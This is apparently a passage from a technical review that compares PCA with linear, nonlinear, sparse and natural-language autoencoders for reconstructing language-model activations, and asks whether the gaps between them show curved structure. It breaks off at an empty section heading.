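A researcher can study how the activations at one layer are arranged by compressing each one into a short code and reconstructing it from that code. If the activations lie in a flat subspace, a linear code with one number per dimension of the subspace reconstructs them exactly. If they lie on a curved surface, a nonlinear code can reconstruct them more accurately than a linear code of the same length, but it can also do so when the activations are not curved.

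### Principal component analysis

PCA starts by subtracting the mean activation x̄ from every activation. With the N centred activations as the rows of X, it then computes the covariance matrix

C = XᵀX / N,

which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. The eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … of C are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance along vᵢ. PCA sorts the directions by eigenvalue and keeps the first k. The code for an activation x consists of the k numbers zᵢ = vᵢ · (x − x̄), and the reconstruction is

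x̂ = x̄ + z₁v₁ + … + zₖvₖ.

The reconstruction loses the variance along the other directions, so the FVU is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The four toy activations (7, 1), (7, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Keeping only the first component therefore gives an FVU of 1/10.

An autoencoder is a network that learns an encoder, which computes a code from the input, and a decoder, which rebuilds the input from the code. According to *Analyzing multimodal probability measures with autoencoders* (2023), researchers introduced autoencoders with a narrow code as a nonlinear version of PCA, because linear autoencoders are essentially equivalent to PCA.

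The equivalence holds because all outputs of a linear autoencoder lie in one flat subspace. On centred data, every output is a weighted sum of the decoder matrix's k columns, so this subspace has at most k dimensions. The point in it nearest to x is the perpendicular projection of x, which a linear encoder can compute. The lowest possible error for a given subspace is therefore the variance outside it, and training only has to find the subspace that holds the most variance.

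For k = 1, the variance along a unit vector w is w₁²λ₁ + w₂²λ₂ + …, where wᵢ is the component of w along vᵢ. The squares wᵢ² add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, and it is largest when w points along v₁. For larger k, each eigenvalue gets a total weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to k. The variance is largest when the k largest eigenvalues each get weight 1.

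The code can still differ from PCA's. If the encoder mixes the k numbers with an invertible matrix and the decoder undoes the mixing, the reconstruction does not change. A single code unit therefore need not match any principal component, even in a perfectly trained network. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) likewise notes that a linear autoencoder may use a different basis from PCA but spans the same subspace.

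### What a nonlinear decoder adds

A nonlinear decoder can produce a curved surface. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of a sheet rolled up in a higher-dimensional space, where two numbers can locate any point on it.

Points spread evenly on a circle are a simpler case. If the radius is 1, the variance is 1/2 in every direction in the plane, so one principal component explains half of the total variance. A code that stores the angle θ loses nothing, because the decoder can return (cos θ, sin θ).

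The circle needs a nonlinear encoder as well as a nonlinear decoder, but half a circle does not. With one code number, the lowest possible FVUs are:

| Encoder | Decoder | Full circle | Half circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear (PCA) | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Nonlinear | Linear | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Linear | Nonlinear | 0.50 | 0 |
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | 0 | 0 |

A linear decoder can only produce outputs on a straight line, so no encoder can do better than projecting onto the best line. A linear encoder fails on the full circle because it gives different points the same code. If it stores the horizontal coordinate x, the points above and below the axis at x share a code, and the decoder's best output is halfway between them. On the upper half of the circle, each x belongs to only one point, so a nonlinear decoder can compute the height as √(1 − x²).

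The general condition is that some linear projection onto the code keeps all points distinct, as *Model reduction of parametric ordinary differential equations via autoencoders* (2025) also states. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) compared the two mixed designs and found that the one with a linear decoder underfitted more than the one with a linear encoder in every test case.

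A real network cannot quite reach an FVU of zero on the full circle, because its encoder is continuous while the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0. The encoder has to go back through the whole range of codes within some short arc, and the network reconstructs the points there badly. If that arc holds 1 percent of the points, the FVU is about 0.02.

The gap also depends on the size of the code, so measuring it at one size can miss curvature that would be obvious at another. Two principal components rebuild the circle exactly, so the gap falls from 0.5 to 0 when the code grows from one number to two. The gap can persist at larger code sizes if the curve winds through more dimensions. Suppose the point at angle θ has the 100 coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 50θ, sin 50θ. These coordinates vary equally and are uncorrelated, so ten principal components leave 90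 percent of the variance unexplained, while the angle alone leaves none.

Small neighbourhoods of activations are less informative about overall curvature, because a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost flat. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that these neighbourhoods are almost flat at every layer, but a 10-degree arc of a circle also has only about 0.05 percent of its variance off the best straight line.

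### Gaps without curvature

Three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle produce the same gap of 0.5 between PCA and a fully nonlinear code as the circle does. Their variance is equal in all directions of the plane, so one principal component leaves half of it unexplained. A nonlinear code can number the clusters 1, 2 and 3 and map each number back to the right corner.

Language models have clusters of this kind. In Pythia-160M, the embedding depends only on the token, so it takes only about 50,000 values, one per vocabulary entry. A sufficiently flexible code could store the token's index in one number and use it to look up the vector. Delisle and Tan found that the first two principal components of these embeddings explain only 9.4 percent of the variance, so the gap could be as large as about 0.9. It would persist on new text because the same tokens recur. In practice,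 a small MLP would have trouble learning such an arbitrary mapping from indices to vectors.

Activations of different lengths can also create a gap between linear and nonlinear reconstruction. Suppose each activation points in one of three directions, 120 degrees apart, with a length between 1 and 2. One principal component again leaves half of the variance unexplained. A nonlinear code can reconstruct every activation from a single number, using 1 to 2 for lengths along the first direction, 3 to 4 for the second and 5 to 6 for the third. The gap is large even though the activations lie on three straight segments, with one feature active at a time in its own fixed direction, as the linear representation hypothesis describes.

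A few outlier tokens have a similar effect. Suppose 1 percent of tokens have a value of 50 along one direction, while the others are spread evenly from −1 to 1 along another. PCA uses its one component for the outliers and loses everything about the ordinary tokens. A nonlinear code can store the ordinary values as they are and reserve the number 5 for the outliers. Its FVU is only 0.013 lower than PCA's, even though it keeps all the ordinary content, because the outliers account for nearly all the variance.

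The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a nonlinear autoencoder that has not finished training, or has too little data, can score no better than PCA on a curved set. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) compared both kinds of autoencoder, trained on synthetic data, with a theory based on PCA. The linear one departed from PCA only when there were fewer samples than dimensions. The nonlinear one, which had a single hidden layer, departed more and over a wider range, and the mismatch faded only at about three samples per dimension. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, that would be about 12,300 samples, and deeper autoencoders may need many more.

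### Making the comparison fair

Both codes should have the same number of units, but this alone does not give them the same capacity. A single real number with enough decimal places can take a different value for every activation in the training set, and a flexible decoder can memorize which activation goes with each value. Testing on held-out activations exposes this memorization. Each document should be used only for training or only for testing, since tokens from the same passage tend to have similar activations. Rounding both codes to the same precision, or adding the same relative noise to them, would match their capacities more closely.

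A useful control for training is the same deep network with its activation functions and any normalization between layers removed, since both are nonlinear. The remaining matrices multiply out to a single matrix, so this network can at best match PCA. Suppose PCA has an FVU of 0.10, the deep linear network reaches 0.15 and the nonlinear one reaches 0.12. The nonlinear network does worse than PCA, but the linear network's result shows that this training procedure can add 0.05 to the FVU by itself, so a better-trained nonlinear network might well beat PCA.

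Random seeds matter mainly for nonlinear autoencoders, which can reach a different solution from each random start. PCA has one best subspace unless the eigenvalues on either side of the cutoff are equal. A researcher who reports only the best of ten autoencoder runs should choose it on separate validation data, because otherwise the luckiest run will exaggerate the gap between the autoencoder and PCA.

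These controls help show that a gap is real, but not that curvature causes it. To check for clusters, a researcher could subtract the average activation of each token type and repeat the comparison. If the gap vanishes, differences between tokens probably caused it. A researcher could also keep PCA's code and replace only the decoder with an MLP. PCA's coordinates are uncorrelated, so no linear decoder can predict the discarded ones from the code. Any improvement on held-out data must come from a nonlinear dependence between the kept and discarded coordinates, as on the half circle. However, this test misses the full circle because the linear encoder has already merged the points.

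Theory offers limited help in interpreting what the network has learned. According to *Beyond Linear and Overcomplete Regimes* (2026), the structure of the representations that nonlinear models learn is largely an open question. Most earlier theory covers simplified cases, such as autoencoders whose codes are longer than their inputs.

### A worse reconstruction that finds more structure

In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) study artificial data for which they can calculate what each autoencoder learns. Every data point is random noise with a variance of 1 in each direction, plus a hidden number λ along a direction u and another, ν, along a direction v. They then shrink the data along v until its variance there is exactly 1, as in pure noise.

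In the main example, λ follows a standard normal distribution, and ν is √2 when λ is more than about 0.67 from zero and −√2 otherwise. λ and ν are uncorrelated because λ and −λ always give the same ν, but λ determines ν completely. In the plane of u and v, the data form a blurred U, with both ends high along v and the middle low. PCA uses only the covariance matrix, so it finds u, where the variance is 2, but cannot distinguish v from noise.

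The autoencoder in this study has one hidden neuron. It computes s = w · x for a learned vector w, applies a fixed function σ, and outputs σ(s)w. If w has length 1, the squared error is

‖x‖² − 2sσ(s) + σ(s)².

For a linear autoencoder, σ(s) = s and the last two terms reduce to −s², so training maximizes the variance of s, which is PCA. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so the terms equal −s² only where s is positive. Training therefore favours a direction along which the data extend far on the positive side.

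This makes it possible to find v. If w tilts slightly from u towards v, points with large positive λ move further to the positive side. The gain grows in proportion to the tilt, while the loss of variance grows only with its square, so a small enough tilt always gives a net gain. The function tanh treats s and −s symmetrically, so it gives no such advantage, and in this example it does not find v.

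The linear autoencoder nevertheless has the lower reconstruction error, for any choice of σ and on any data. Both autoencoders output a point on the line along w, and the linear one outputs the projection of x, which is the closest point to x on that line. In simulations with 2,000 dimensions, Conde Mendes and colleagues confirmed this on training and test data. They also used each learned vector to classify points by the sign of their coordinate along v. The linear autoencoder's vector did no better than chance, while the vectors from ReLU and several other nonlinear functions did much better. With enough data, ReLU also classified better than ELU, a smoother function, even though ReLU had the higher test loss.

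The losses differ by only a tiny share of the total variance. The 2,000 dimensions have a total variance of 2,001, and the best direction accounts for 2 of that. The linear autoencoder's FVU is therefore about 0.999, and a trained nonlinear autoencoder's FVU is between that and 1. A direction can contain structure necessary for classification while barely affecting the reconstruction.

The model proves that a lower linear loss does not rule out nonlinear structure in the data, but it doesn't imply that nonlinear autoencoders generally reconstruct worse. The decoder here multiplies one number by one vector, so its reconstructions all lie on a straight line and are bound to have a higher loss than PCA's. A decoder with more neurons could follow the U by predicting part of the coordinate along v from the coordinate along u. Conde Mendes and colleagues report a similar mismatch in simulations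 when the autoencoder's width changes, but they leave open the theory of wider networks and of other kinds of dependence. Whether real activations contain directions like v, with ordinary variance but hidden structure, is a separate empirical question.

### Two numbers for Llama's residual stream

Experiments with dense nonlinear autoencoders on language models are scarce. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) trained one on activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They recorded the residual stream before every attention block and every MLP, using only the last token of each Wikipedia passage, which gave 64 vectors of 4,096 numbers per passage. A single autoencoder compressed the vectors from all 64 depths in steps to two numbers, then expanded them back to full size. They trained it on 85,000 sets of 64 vectors and tested it on another 15,000.

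In Fernando and Guitchounts's plot, the share of test-set variance explained jumps after the early layers and then rises slowly, but they give no figures in the text. They also ran PCA on vectors from all depths together, but their layer-by-layer PCA curve uses 100 components. Since their nonlinear method compresses each vector to two numbers and PCA compresses it to 100, the results don't show how much the two methods differ in reconstruction at the same number of dimensions.

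Pooling activations from different layers also makes the autoencoder's own curve hard to interpret. The average activation changes from layer to layer, so a code that only identifies the layer can reduce the error. Activations also grow with depth, so the squared-error loss gives later layers more weight in training. Both effects could raise the score in later layers without any curvature.

In the two-number code, the average path through the model bends in the early layers and straightens later. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the dynamics are remarkably low-dimensional. But they chose the two-number code themselves, and a smooth path through it would be good evidence for their conclusion only if most of the activation could be rebuilt from the two numbers at every depth. The path across layers can also curve even if the activations at each layer form a flat set, just as a stack of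 flat cards can lean in a curve.

PCA alone can produce strong changes with depth. Delisle and Tan's variance shares for Pythia-160M give the following errors for a two-number PCA code fitted separately to the raw activations at each layer:

| Activations | FVU with two components |
|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.91 |
| Layer 0 | 0.86 |
| Layer 1 | 0.74 |
| Layer 2 | 0.38 |
| Layer 3 | 0.06 |
| Layer 6 | 0.07 |
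| Layer 8 | 0.12 |
| Layer 9 | 0.20 |
| Layer 10 | 0.47 |
| Layer 11 | 0.34 |
| After final normalization | 0.92 |

The low errors in the middle layers come almost entirely from massive activations. A nonlinear two-number code trained on the same data would show a similar drop in error across the early layers even if it reconstructed activations no better than PCA. The Llama curve probably has another cause, since Fernando and Guitchounts left out the first token, where most of that model's massive activations occur.

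Layer-by-layer comparisons of PCA with a nonlinear autoencoder of the same code size are hard to find for language models, and may not exist. The table above covers only linear reconstruction. For dense codes, it is therefore unknown whether the reconstruction gap between the two methods grows or shrinks with depth, or whether it is substantial at any layer.

In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms and Wiggins (2026) also look for curved structure, using code units that are quadratic functions of the activation. For example, such a unit can compute x₁² + x₂² and so detect points at a certain distance from the origin in any direction, which no single weighted sum can do. They report that combining these units into groups systematically improves reconstruction in language models.

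An earlier paper, *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), plots the activations in the three-dimensional subspace that matters most to each group of units. Each plot is a linear slice of the activations, so any shape in it comes from the activations and not from the autoencoder. About half of the groups showed additional nonlinear structure. This is better evidence of curvature than a low reconstruction error would be, but it covers selected groups and does not show how much of a layer's total variance is curved.

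### Text as a code

A written description of an activation can serve as a nonlinear code for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a language model to write such descriptions and another to read them. The first copy receives an activation in place of a token's embedding and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, which has no layers beyond the one under study, reads the text, and an affine map turns its final activation into the reconstruction. Gradients cannot pass through the text's discrete tokens, so the first copy is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller squared error.

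Both copies first train on summaries written by another model. They typically explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance after this initial training and 60 to 80 percent after full training. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, the figure rose from 38 to 71 percent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale all activations to the same length beforehand, so the scores measure only how well direction is reconstructed.

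These scores use a constant guess of the mean activation as their zero point, not PCA. A fair comparison with PCA is hard to define because 500 tokens can carry very different amounts of information. With a vocabulary of 100,000, they could carry at most about 8,300 bits, or 520 16-bit numbers. If the text is as predictable as ordinary prose is to Llama-3.1-8B, whose loss of 2.60 corresponds to 3.75 bits per token, they carry about 1,900 bits, or 120 such numbers. PCA with that many components might do better or worse than the text.

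Most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' meaning. Shuffling their bullet points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowers the score only slightly, while cutting them to two or three sentences lowers it a lot. The descriptions also contain many false claims about the input text. Deleting a true claim hurts the reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference is noisy. The method can also work without readable text, since some early runs without the practice on summaries produced garbled text even as their scores rose.

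A high score for a text code is weak evidence about the shape of the activations. The model computes every activation from its input, so the full input text is a perfect code. Running the model on that text again returns the activation exactly, however the activations are arranged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take activations from inputs longer than the maximum description length, so a description can't copy the whole input, though it sometimes quotes part of it.

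To measure how well copying alone could work, Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reader to rebuild layer-24 activations of Qwen3-8B from only the last 12 tokens of the input, without a description. It explained 64 percent of the variance on held-out documents. An autoencoder that received the activations at 12 successive positions explained about 80 percent, and its descriptions copied 11.2 consecutive tokens on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Much of a description's performance could therefore come from repeating the most recent words.

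Bazzani and Mossing also gave the writer activations from several layers. In the standard version, the writer receives one layer-24 activation and the reader rebuilds it. In the multilayer version, the writer receives the activations after layers 8 to 35 for the same token, while the reader still rebuilds only layer 24. The multilayer descriptions were better than the standard ones at revealing a concept the researchers had inserted at layer 12, and at revealing a secret word in modified models where the word had been clearer in early layers than at layer 24. On the other tests, they did about as well or better.

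Bazzani and Mossing also had the reader rebuild layers 24, 20, 16, 12 and 8. In one design, each reconstruction came from a separate token in the reader's last layer, and in the other, it came from the reader's own layer at the matching depth. Neither design clearly made the descriptions more informative. Because the experiment judged the designs by that measure, it does not show which layers are easier to rebuild.

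As training went on, the reconstruction reward kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem and when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help rebuild the activation may crowd out details that matter more to a reader.

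## Sparse autoencoders and the error they leave

Most nonlinear reconstructions of language model activations at a single layer come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Like other nonlinear codes, an SAE can reconstruct activations better than PCA even if the activations do not lie on a curved surface.

### Where the nonlinearity sits

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan train first compute a code z from the activation x, then a reconstruction x̂ from the code:

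z = TopK(ReLU(W(x − x̄ − b) + c))

x̂ = x̄ + b + Dz

Here x̄ is the mean activation, W and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned constant vectors. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, and TopK keeps the k = 64 largest entries and sets the rest to 0. Each column of D has length 1 and is one direction in the dictionary.

The second step only adds up directions, so all the nonlinearity is in the first. If two activations have the same active directions, the SAE applies the same affine map to both, and both reconstructions lie in the same flat subspace of at most 64 dimensions. A different set of active directions gives a different map and a different subspace. The same is true of JumpReLU SAEs, which keep every entry above a learned threshold instead of a fixed number of entries.

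PCA uses the same subspace for all tokens, while an SAE can use different directions for each token. Suppose each activation lies along one of 100 perpendicular directions, with positive and negative values equally likely and the same spread along each direction. One principal component leaves 99 percent of the variance unexplained. An SAE whose dictionary contains these directions and their opposites reconstructs every activation exactly using one active direction per token, even though the data has no curved structure.

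An SAE can also have a lower error than PCA on curved data. On a circle, one principal component leaves half of the variance unexplained. An SAE with eight evenly spaced directions and one active at a time leaves only 5 percent, because it approximates each point by its projection onto the nearest direction. A lower error than PCA's is therefore evidence that different tokens need different subspaces, but the activations could lie on either a set of flat pieces or a curve.

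### SAEs against PCA

Delisle and Tan compared their SAEs with two kinds of PCA. Fixed PCA uses the 64 components after PC1 for every token. Adaptive PCA picks, for each token, the 64 components outside PC1 with the largest squared coefficients. The table gives the content error at each model's middle layer. Its last column is for SAEs trained on activations without PC1:

| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard SAE | SAE without PC1 |
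|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.141 | 0.138 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 | 0.150 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.247 | 0.233 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.595 | 0.472 | 0.316 | 0.212 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.523 | 0.426 | 0.207 | 0.204 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.522 | 0.435 | 0.210 | 0.208 |

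These activations come from the SAEs' training data, but the errors on separate test text are nearly the same, so overfitting can explain little of the difference.

Adaptive PCA keeps the perpendicular directions that PCA finds and adds only selection, so comparing it with fixed PCA isolates the effect of selection. Selection accounts for between 23 percent (Pythia-6.9B) and 57 percent (Pythia-70M) of the SAE's advantage over fixed PCA. The rest comes from the SAE's dictionary, which has four times as many directions as the activation has dimensions, and whose directions can be at any angle to one another.

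The comparison favors PCA in one way and the SAE in another. Content error ignores PC1, and all 64 PCA coefficients lie outside it, while the standard SAE also has to reconstruct PC1 with its 64 features. However, the SAE's code also records which features are active. For GPT-2, this choice of 64 features out of 3,072 can carry up to about 440 bits, as much as 28 numbers of 16 bits each. Fixed PCA would still have a larger error with 28 more components. Its first 64 explain 46 percent of the content variance, and later components explain less each, so 92 components would leave at least 34 percent unexplained, compared with the SAE's 14 percent.

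The SAEs nevertheless leave 12 to 32 percent of the content variance unexplained on these activations, and 11 to 33 percent on the test text. Some of this error comes from limits on the dictionary size and the number of active features. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, the median content error fell from 0.149 to 0.131 when Delisle and Tan doubled the dictionary size, and to 0.113 when they doubled the number of active features instead.

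### Rebuilding PC1 from different features

SAEs trained on the same activations from different random initializations reconstruct PC1 from different features, where a feature is a dictionary direction together with its coefficient. Suppose PC1 is the horizontal axis and an activation's component along it is (6, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) and coefficient 6 reconstructs this component exactly. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with coefficient 5, also reconstruct it exactly, because their horizontal parts add up to 6 and their vertical parts cancel.

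In a space of hundreds of dimensions, the vertical axis in this example could be any direction at right angles to PC1, so there are infinitely many such pairs. All of them have zero error, and TopK limits the number of active features but not the size of their coefficients, so nothing in training favors one pair over another.

Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if the other SAE has a direction whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7. In the standard SAEs, about 47 to 66 percent of all features are shared. Of the 38 to 106 features per model that jointly rebuild PC1, at most 2.6 percent are shared.

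These features are few, but many of them appear very important. Delisle and Tan rank each feature by how much the model's loss rises when they set its coefficient to 0. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the top 50 features have no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

Most of this apparent importance comes from breaking the cancellation. In the example, removing one of the two features changes the vertical value from 0 to 4 or −4. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that lies at right angles to PC1. In four models, this reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the rise in loss without changing the reconstruction of PC1. So a large effect on the loss is poor evidence that a feature represents a concept the model uses.

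A penalty on the sum of the coefficients removes much of the ambiguity. In the example, the single aligned feature has a coefficient of 6, while the pair's coefficients sum to 10, so the penalty favours the single feature. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6 to 95 percent, while the content error stayed at 0.139. Dictionaries with quite different directions can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so a low error doesn't show which directions the model uses.

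The other solution is to train the SAE without PC1. Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. In the models where important features were shared between runs less often than features in general, the shared proportion of the top 50 rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Across the whole dictionary, the proportion stayed between 44 and 68 percent, so many ordinary features still differ from run to run.

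On the test text, removing PC1 also lowers the content error by 34 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1 to 5 percent in the other eight models. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs use about 63 of their 64 active features partly to rebuild PC1, which leaves almost nothing for the rest of the activation. On ordinary tokens, they use about three such features in GPT-2 but 27 in Qwen, which probably explains why removing PC1 lowers the error so much more in Qwen than in the other models.

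Letting PC1 bypass the SAE also improves the model's predictions. Replacing Qwen's middle-layer activations with standard SAE reconstructions raises the loss by 0.115, compared with 0.065 when PC1 bypasses the SAE. In the other eight models, the bypass reduces the rise in loss by 0.6 to 10.6 percent. In Pythia-6.9B, it reduces content error by 2 percent and the rise in loss by nearly 11 percent.

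### Linear and nonlinear error

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the error that SAEs leave. It used two released collections of SAEs: Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B. Delisle and Tan found that total and content error differ by only about 2 to 5 percent in the typical SAE from these collections, so PC1 should have little effect on the results.

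For each activation x, the error is e(x) = x − SAE(x). Engels and colleagues fitted an affine map to predict this error from x by least squares. They used 150,000 activations for the fit and 97,000 others for the test, and left out the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct them more easily. The map's prediction is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error:

x = SAE(x) + linear error + nonlinear error.

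A linear map can predict part of the error if the SAE lacks some directions. Suppose each activation x is the sum of two perpendicular features and the dictionary contains only the first. The error is then the part of x along the second, which a linear map can extract exactly. A linear map can also predict shrinkage, which occurs when the SAE makes every reconstruction too short. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent shorter than the originals. If the linearly predictable part of the error were only shrinkage, it would point the same way as x. Its cosine similarity with x is about 0.5, so it must contain something else.

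The affine map explains between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues put the general figure at about half. The map explains less when the dictionary is larger or more features are active.

At the middle layers of both Gemma models, with the number of active features held fixed, larger dictionaries reduce only the linear error. The nonlinear error stays at a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. Larger SAEs do worst on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, and the nonlinear error on each token barely changes. A curve fitted to the total error levels off above the constant nonlinear part, which suggests that some linear error would remain even with a very large dictionary. At four other layers, the nonlinear error falls somewhat as the dictionary grows, but few SAEs are available there.

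The linear and nonlinear parts of the error both affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 9B's activations at layer 20 with the SAE's reconstruction, then added back one part of the error at a time. Each part recovered some of the lost accuracy, roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more than expected.

Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error to see whether the two parts contain different things. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of it unexplained, and the one trained on the linear error left 54 percent. In an automated test, a language model described when a feature is active and then used the description to predict the feature's activity on new text. Features from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher. Engels and colleagues take these results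 as evidence that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that the original SAE has yet to learn. The differences support this conclusion but are small.

### Why nonlinear error need not mean curvature

The nonlinear error measures how nonlinearly the SAE behaves on these activations, although its name suggests that this part of the activation has a nonlinear structure. Because x is a linear function of itself, the best affine prediction of x − SAE(x) from x is x minus the best affine prediction of SAE(x). The nonlinear error is therefore, apart from its sign, what an affine map misses when it predicts the SAE's output from its input.

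Reconstruction error can be entirely linear even when the data is curved. If PCA reduces points spread evenly around a circle to their horizontal coordinates, the error is the vertical coordinate, which accounts for half of the variance. All of this error is linear because the vertical coordinate is a linear function of the input x.

An SAE can leave a large nonlinear error even when the data lie on a straight line. Suppose activations are spread evenly from 0 to 1 along one direction, and a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 sets all smaller values to 0 and returns the larger ones unchanged. The SAE's squared error is half of the variance. The best affine correction reduces it to a quarter of the variance, and this remainder is the nonlinear error.

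Engels and colleagues give a similar explanation. They model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense remainder, which could be noise or nonlinear structure. The SAE's error then has three sources: features that the dictionary lacks, the dense remainder, and mistakes that the SAE introduces in the features it has learned. They suspect that the nonlinear error comes mostly from these mistakes and the linear error mostly from the other two sources.

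They tested this on an SAE's own reconstructions, which served as artificial activations because they are sparse sums of known directions. They added random noise either to these activations, to imitate a dense remainder, or to the SAE's output, to imitate mistakes. Across noise levels, the estimate of the SAE's mistakes correlated at 0.90 with the noise in the output and at 0.14 with the noise in the activations. The method did not work as expected on sums of random directions, so it may depend on how the directions in a trained SAE are arranged.

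For each token, Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and the number of active features fixed and searched for a better choice of features and coefficients. This reduced the total error by only 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They could predict 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model, such as the preceding attention and MLP blocks.

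Curvature could still cause some of the nonlinear error. An SAE that approximates a curve with straight pieces switches between features along the curve, and no single matrix can reproduce this switching. But an SAE also switches between features when activations lie on flat pieces and the limit on active features forces it to leave something out, so the size of the nonlinear error isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

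### Deeper autoencoders

If curvature causes much of the error, a nonlinear decoder should reduce it, because an ordinary SAE can only add directions together. Armaan Abraham tested this in a forum post, *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*. He added extra ReLU layers before and after the sparse layer and trained the networks on GPT-2's activations after layer 8. With the same number of active features, the deeper SAEs had lower reconstruction error.

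Abraham did not match the parameter counts of the deep and shallow SAEs, and he used different methods in each to prevent dead features (features that never become active). In his later comparison of how interpretable the features are, all three SAEs had 24,576 sparse features, of which 128 could be active at once. Judging by the layer sizes, the shallow SAE had about 38 million weights, the one with an extra layer on each side had about 78 million, and the one with two extra layers on each side had about 163 million. A fair test would compare the deeper SAEs with wider shallow ones.

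A commenter on the post reported that, in a very small language model, stacking five sparse layers reduced the error by 84 percent compared with one layer. The commenter got similar gains by making a single layer five times as wide, with five times as many active features. If that holds more generally, much of the benefit of stacking layers may come from the larger code.

Deeper SAEs also had more dead features, but Abraham's scored at least as well as the shallow one on automated interpretability tests. One explanation he offers, which doesn't require curved structure, is that the extra layers may group linear features that often occur together and separate them again in the decoder. The post reports no test of how the language model behaves when it runs on the reconstructions.

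An extra nonlinear layer in the encoder alone would improve selection without allowing curved outputs. Comparing this design with an equally sized one that also has a nonlinear decoder would show whether curved outputs themselves reduce the error. Abraham tried the encoder-only design early on but set it aside, partly because design changes affected its dead features differently.

### Adding products of features

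Claflin (2026) tests a more specific nonlinearity in the conference paper *Feature Integration Spaces*. He proposes that activations encode combinations of features as well as the features themselves, and he adds two terms to an SAE's output to capture these combinations. The linear term is another weighted sum of the same features. The nonlinear term uses products of pairs of features, which it computes from the difference between a squared sum and a sum of squares. For two numbers, ((p + q)² − (p² + q²))/2 = pq.

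Claflin trained this model on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, with 50,000 features and up to 1,024 active at once. When he trained all the parts together, the reconstruction error fell from 0.275 for the SAE alone to 0.162, or by 41 percent. He also measured how much the reconstructions changed the model's predictions:

| Terms added to the SAE | Reduction in KL divergence | Improvement in loss |
|---|---|---|
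| Linear only | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Products only | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

The gain therefore carries over to the model's behaviour, but almost none of it requires the products. Once the linear term is present, adding the products improves the KL divergence by one percentage point and the loss by half a point. The 16.5 percent improvement that Claflin highlights is the products' share of the total improvement. In an earlier version, where he trained the added terms after the SAE, the linear term again made up most of the correction, at 95.5 percent.

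The large effect of the linear term is puzzling. The SAE's decoder already forms a weighted sum of the features, and adding another weighted sum of the same features just changes the weights. As Claflin writes the formula, the decoder could therefore produce the same result without the linear term. The term may help by making training easier, or its benefit may come from a detail that the formula leaves out.

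The added terms contain about a third of the model's 496 million parameters. Claflin does not compare the model with an ordinary SAE of the same total size, which could have about 50% more features. He trained a second SAE on the first one's errors and reports that this did not significantly improve the results. This makes it less likely that extra parameters of any kind would have helped, but it is a weaker control than a single larger SAE trained from the start.

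Claflin also tested whether feature combinations affect the model's output. He chose one of 7,500 combination features because it responded strongly to sentences that varied in formality and emotion. Changing its value affected the four kinds of vocabulary in a way that the separate effects of formality and emotion did not explain (p = 0.027). Because he chose the feature for its sensitivity to these two qualities, the result is only weak evidence that such combinations are common in the model.

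### Error size and model behaviour

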